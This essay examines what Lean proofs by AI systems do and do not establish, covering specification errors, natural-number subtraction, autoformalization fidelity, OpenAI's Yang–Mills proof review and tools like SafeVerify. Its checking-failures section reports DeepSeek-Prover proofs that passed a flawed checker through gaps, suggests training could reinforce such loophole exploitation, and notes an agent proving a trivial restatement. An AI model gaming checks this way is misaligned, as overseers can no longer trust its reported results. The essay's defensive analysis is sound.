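Tolmach and Klaus call this excellent bug-finding but deny that it answers the question "is this code correct?" When a model rewrites a program in Lean and proves something about the rewritten version, the result applies to the original only if the two versions behave alike. A model that misunderstands the program may repeat the misunderstanding in both the Lean version and the specification, and Lean will still accept the proof.

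Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that he is "very optimistic" about the field, but that hearing someone has formally verified a system gives him little confidence in it, because people mean so many different things by the phrase. SP1 Hypercube, which produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, illustrates his point. In October 2025, its developers announced a joint effort to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips", the components that carry out its basic instructions. Gunton (2026) later had to explain in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong properties for only certain parts of the system.

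A test of a verified file-compression library was more encouraging. The tester, writing on kirancodes.me, removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. Claude then tested the library overnight with 16 fuzzers in parallel. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the result that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the library's own code. Lean's design prevents many such errors even in programs without proofs, so the proofs only partly explain this result. Claude also found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

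The critics are right that the difficulty now lies in specifying what the software should do. This shift is still progress, because proofs used to take so much work that verification was impractical for nearly everyone, while developers can often find some simple property that they are sure they want.

Yang and his co-authors acknowledge in their 2026 article in *Communications of the ACM* that AI-generated specifications may not match what developers intended, and they propose tools that help developers write specifications interactively. For the sorting program, such a tool could show the user some outputs that the draft specification allows. Many people who wouldn't think to write "the output is a permutation of the input" would see at once that an empty list is wrong. VERINA's deliberately wrong outputs work similarly, except that its developers prepared them in advance.

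Google's zerocopy team is trying another way to help, according to Lean's slides. Rust normally prevents memory errors, but programmers can mark code as "unsafe" to switch off some of the protection. They usually explain in a comment why the code is safe anyway. The team's tool, Anneal, lets them write a Lean specification in the same comment, so the people who know what the code is supposed to do can state it there.

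Both approaches depend on somebody noticing that a requirement is missing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with programs that break implicit rules about how they should work, usually without crashing or giving any other signal that automated tools can detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. A model can therefore help with unwritten requirements, but a developer still has to decide whether the behaviour it flags is a mistake.

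## What a checked proof leaves unchecked

Like developers who write specifications, mathematicians who use Lean may end up with a valid proof of something other than what they meant. Subtraction is a well-known source of this mistake, because subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one in Lean gives 0.

In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another gives a natural number. There are no negative natural numbers, so subtraction stops at zero, and 3 − 5 = 0. This is a deliberate convention, because a function in Lean has to return a value of the right type for every input. Suppose a bank uses it:

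```
def withdraw (balance amount : Nat) : Nat := balance - amount

theorem never_overdrawn (balance amount : Nat) :
    0 ≤ withdraw balance amount :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

The theorem appears to show that nobody can overdraw an account. Its proof is a library lemma that no natural number is below zero, and the kernel correctly accepts it. But the theorem holds only because the program stores balances as natural numbers, which cannot represent a debt. A customer who has £3 can still withdraw £5, which leaves a balance of £0 and a £2 loss for the bank.

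The same convention changes the truth of some very ordinary claims:

| Claim | Integers | Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* for all *a* and *b* | True | False: (3 − 5) + 5 = 5 |
| *x* − 5 = 0 only when *x* = 5 | True | False: 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 also work |
| *a* − *b* ≥ 0 for all *a* and *b* | False | True |

If a translator turns a true claim into a false formal statement, the prover wastes compute, but nobody is misled. The last row is the dangerous one because Lean will accept a proof that seems to support a claim the reader should reject.

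### Why compiling is not enough

A formal statement can compile even if it mistranslates the original claim, because compiling only checks that its names exist and its types fit together. Yang and colleagues cited evidence in 2024 that the share of translations that compile doesn't track human judgements of their quality. BLEU, a standard machine-translation score that counts shared runs of words, doesn't track those judgements either. Two logically equivalent statements can look quite different, and changing one symbol can reverse a statement's meaning.

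Mistranslations do little harm in training, because a proof of a mistranslated theorem is still valid and the prover can learn from it. For AlphaProof, a model turned about a million informal problems into a hundred million formal theorems, which the prover tried both to prove and to disprove. A mistranslation does harm when someone presents the result as an answer to the original question.

A better test than compiling is to try to prove each of two statements from the other, as VERINA does with specifications. Yang and his co-authors had already done this in 2024 with LeanEuclid, a benchmark built from Book I of Euclid's *Elements* and a set of modern geometry problems. A model translated each theorem into Lean, and an automated solver then tried to derive the model's version from a human-written one, and vice versa. GPT-4 often failed this test. Euclid was also hard to translate because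 he left part of the reasoning to his diagrams. His first proposition constructs an equilateral triangle from two circles but never proves that the circles meet, which is obvious from the diagram but doesn't follow from his axioms. The LeanEuclid team used solvers to fill in such steps, so the model only had to translate what Euclid had written.

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but the problem remains. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that translates theorems and reviews its own translations, using 143 problems from theoretical computer science. Nearly all of its statements compiled, but only about 57–62% were faithful to the original. The team used GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and stronger models might do better.

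Checking a formal statement by comparison requires a trusted statement, which new research usually lacks. Chen and colleagues describe a system called Theo that instead tests a new definition with auxiliary lemmas, simple facts that should follow if the definition is right. For `withdraw`, an obvious lemma is that the new balance plus the amount withdrawn equals the old balance. With a balance of £3 and a withdrawal of £5, this would require 0 + 5 = 3, so the proof fails and reveals the mistake.

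ShadowBench, another method in their survey, breaks a reference claim into several smaller consequences called shadows. A translation passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. The first condition rules out translations that are too weak, and the second rules out those that are too strong.

These tests are well worth running, but somebody has to choose the lemmas or shadows, and a model that has misunderstood a concept may choose lemmas that fit its misunderstanding. In *Lea*, Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026) therefore reserve the last step for a person. Their software marks a theorem as "verified" once it passes the machine checks, but only a mathematician can mark it as "audited". The software removes that mark if anyone later changes the code or the files it depends on. In their case study, one of the AI agents proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma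 instead of the intended result, and the mathematician had to correct it.

### What the Yang–Mills committee checked

In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, written in Lean, that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The physicists Yang (not Kaiyu Yang) and Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954 (4gravitons, 2026, *Yang-Mills Exists*). Physicists use it to describe the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Showing this is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", is still open.

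OpenAI had supplied its own formal theorem as the test of its claim, and it gave the material to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. They had a harder job than the people who checked the Riemann hypothesis, whose formal statement was already in mathlib. Physicists have several rigorous ways to define a quantum field theory, and anyone who formalizes one must choose among them, partly based on what Lean's libraries already contain.

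On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking the definitions and problem statements against the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version against the informal treatment. They posted the proof on GitHub a week later. Mathematicians had been frustrated for weeks by then, according to Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026).

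In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first, OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, and a kernel cannot check attribution.

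This is the best evidence for the objection that a checked proof is only as good as its statement. A leading AI company had produced a valid proof of an important theorem, but the theorem fell short of the announcement. The episode also shows an advantage of formal proof, because the experts could concentrate on what the result meant and reached a verdict in about a month. With an ordinary paper, they would also have had to check every step of the argument.

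Gross's group has more to examine. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, the wider AI result also concerns quantum chromodynamics (the full theory of the strong force) and ways to complete the Standard Model of particle physics. The committee released OpenAI's remaining material on November 25 and marked it as unassessed.

### Reasoning that can't be fully formalized

Outside mathematics, people often disagree more about the premises than about what follows from them. Formal logic can't settle whether a scan shows a tumour, or how much risk a patient should accept for a few more years of life.

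The same limit applies to smaller decisions. Suppose a model advises someone to leave at 9:05 for a 9:40 train, because the walk takes 25 minutes and the traveller wants ten minutes to spare. Software can check the addition, but it can't prove that the train will run, that 25 minutes is realistic with a heavy suitcase, or that this traveller will be happy with ten minutes.

Yang and his co-authors acknowledge that complete formalization is too rigid for many such problems. Their answer is verified reasoning in natural language, in which a model formalizes the parts that suit a formal system and explains the rest in ordinary words. They divide progress towards it into five levels:

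| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reasons step by step in ordinary language, without checks |
| 1 | Uses a language model to look for errors in the steps |
| 2 | Passes calculations to ordinary software |
| 3 | Moves between ordinary language and a formal system such as Lean, choosing what to formalize |
| 4 | Recognizes the mathematics in everyday tasks, such as travel planning, and reasons about it rigorously |

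At the end of 2024, Yang and his coauthors knew of no system at level 3. Programs such as SatLM and LINC had a model translate a whole problem into logic and then left the reasoning to a solver. That works badly if the problem depends on common sense, because someone has to write down every assumption. Under Yang's proposal, a person would still need to read the informal parts and check how they connect to the formal ones. The proposal only partly answers the objection, since it guarantees only some of the steps, but those may well be the ones people find tedious to check.

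In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Jinluan Yang and colleagues (2026) tried something close to level 3, using logic solvers and Python code instead of Lean. In one of their example puzzles, Alice scored higher than Bob, Charlie scored lower than Alice, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. The question is whether Bob or Diana scored higher.

A model reasoning in ordinary language answered "Diana". A solver can test this answer by looking for scores that fit all three facts but make it wrong. Alice 10, Bob 8, Charlie 5 and Diana 6 are such scores, so the conclusion doesn't follow, and the model can correct the mistake before building on it.

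The team trained small models to work this way. A larger model first wrote solutions, then other models split them into steps and wrote a formal check for each. The team ran the checks and discarded those whose results didn't match the reasoning and couldn't be reconciled with it. After learning from these examples, the small models practised on harder problems, with a reward for correct final answers. Here are the results for models with 7 billion parameters:

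| Model | Average over six benchmarks | 2024 AIME, a school mathematics contest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, the starting point | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| Trained on the same data without formal checks | 37.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 43.7 | 9.4 |
| SimpleTIR, which runs Python code as it reasons | 49.4 | 41.0 |
| Trained with formal checks | 51.9 | 20.8 |

The average gain of about 15 points over training without formal checks overstates their benefit, because training without them produced an unusually weak model, which did worse on the contest than the model it started from. SimpleTIR, a stronger baseline, averaged only 2.5 points below the model trained with the checks and did far better on the contest, where calculation matters more.

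The gains also varied by subject in a way that fits the objection. The new model scored 15 points higher than the one trained without checks on a test of logical reasoning, but only five points higher on graduate-level science questions, which also require factual knowledge. Cao and colleagues suggest that problems with the science benchmark may explain the weak results there.

They also report that a formal check disproved 39.3% of the steps in solutions that reached the right answer. This suggests that solutions with correct answers often contain bad reasoning. However, a solver only sees the formal translation of a step, so some of the steps it rejected may be sound but badly translated by a model. The training method doesn't remove this problem, because its main reward depends on the final answer and not on whether each step is valid.

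One of their findings supports Yang's idea that a model should choose what to formalize. In an early version, every step had to end with a formal verdict, which led models to avoid simple calculations. Instead of adding two numbers, for example, they would guess the total and check it with a solver. They did substantially better at mathematics once the team let them calculate directly and use formal checks where these helped.

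MiroMind, the company that hired Yang, approaches factual errors differently. Its "Verifiable AI" page offers some paying subscribers $100 for each factual mistake, invented citation or broken chain of reasoning that they report and the company acknowledges. MiroMind checks medical claims against sources such as the World Health Organization and peer-reviewed journals, and legal claims against official statutes and case databases. The page, which doesn't mention Yang, gives the total on offer as $10 million in one place and $1 million in another. The smaller figure fits its stated limit of 10,000 errors.

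A user can look up the recommended dose of a drug in an authoritative source but can't prove it as a theorem. But journals contain mistakes and official guidance changes, so agreement with such sources is weaker than proof. MiroMind's payment scheme depends on a user noticing the error and on the company agreeing to pay. It gives the company a reason to make fewer mistakes, but it gives a user little evidence about whether any particular answer is right.

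### When the checking goes wrong

Even in mathematics, someone has to run the check properly. In April 2025, Jiang (2025) started a discussion titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2* on the Lean community's chat forum about a new prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The prover had apparently solved a record 49 problems from PutnamBench, a collection based on a difficult university contest. Within a day, another user noticed that two proofs in DeepSeek's paper seemed to prove nothing of substance. Both turned out to be incomplete, and users soon found a third incomplete proof among the solutions DeepSeek had published for another benchmark.

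All three proofs used a command that helps human authors search for a suitable lemma. If the search fails, the command can leave a gap in the proof, with a warning. DeepSeek's checking software had evidently missed the problem and counted the proofs as complete. Most people in the discussion blamed that software rather than Lean's kernel. The mistake had little effect on the second benchmark, where one participant put the effect at 0.4% of the score on one half of the problems.

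The model could have learned to exploit this loophole without any intent to cheat, since finding it once by accident would have been enough for training to reinforce it.

While investigating, users found an unrelated bug in a newer version of Lean. For certain unfinished proofs, the command that should list every axiom listed none. But when one user tried to build on such an unfinished theorem, the kernel rejected the attempt because it had never accepted the theorem. DeepSeek had used an older version of Lean, so this bug probably played no part in its mistake.

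Some specialists in formal verification draw a broader conclusion, that theorem proving is not robust against an adversary. Proof assistants were developed by and for people who wanted their proofs to be correct. These systems let users add axioms, redefine notation and run their own code while a file compiles. ACL2, an older system, has a feature that lets users take responsibility for soundness, and they can use it to make the system accept that 1 + 1 = 3. An expert reading a colleague's file would probably spot the trick, but nobody can read millions of lines from an AI that closely.

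The objection is strong against anyone who trusts a tick mark on a screen, but much weaker against a finished proof that someone else rechecks. A tool called SafeVerify, which Patel and colleagues built into their software, combines three defences:

| What might be wrong | How to catch it |
|---|---|
| The proof has a gap, or the software that ran it missed an error | Run the finished proof through the kernel again, in a separate program |
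| The proof relies on an extra assumption | Compare its axioms with a short list of permitted ones |
| The AI proved an altered, easier statement | Compare each statement with a trusted copy |

The axiom-listing bug shows why it is better to use all three. A reader who relied on the list alone would have missed the gap, but a second run through the kernel would have found it. All of this takes careful engineering rather than a new theory of trustworthy AI, and Lean's developers have already done much of that engineering.

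Comparing a statement with a trusted copy only helps if the copy is right. Patel and colleagues mention a run by another system, LeanMarathon, that needed some mathematics missing from mathlib. The run produced code that passed every structural check but established nothing mathematically.
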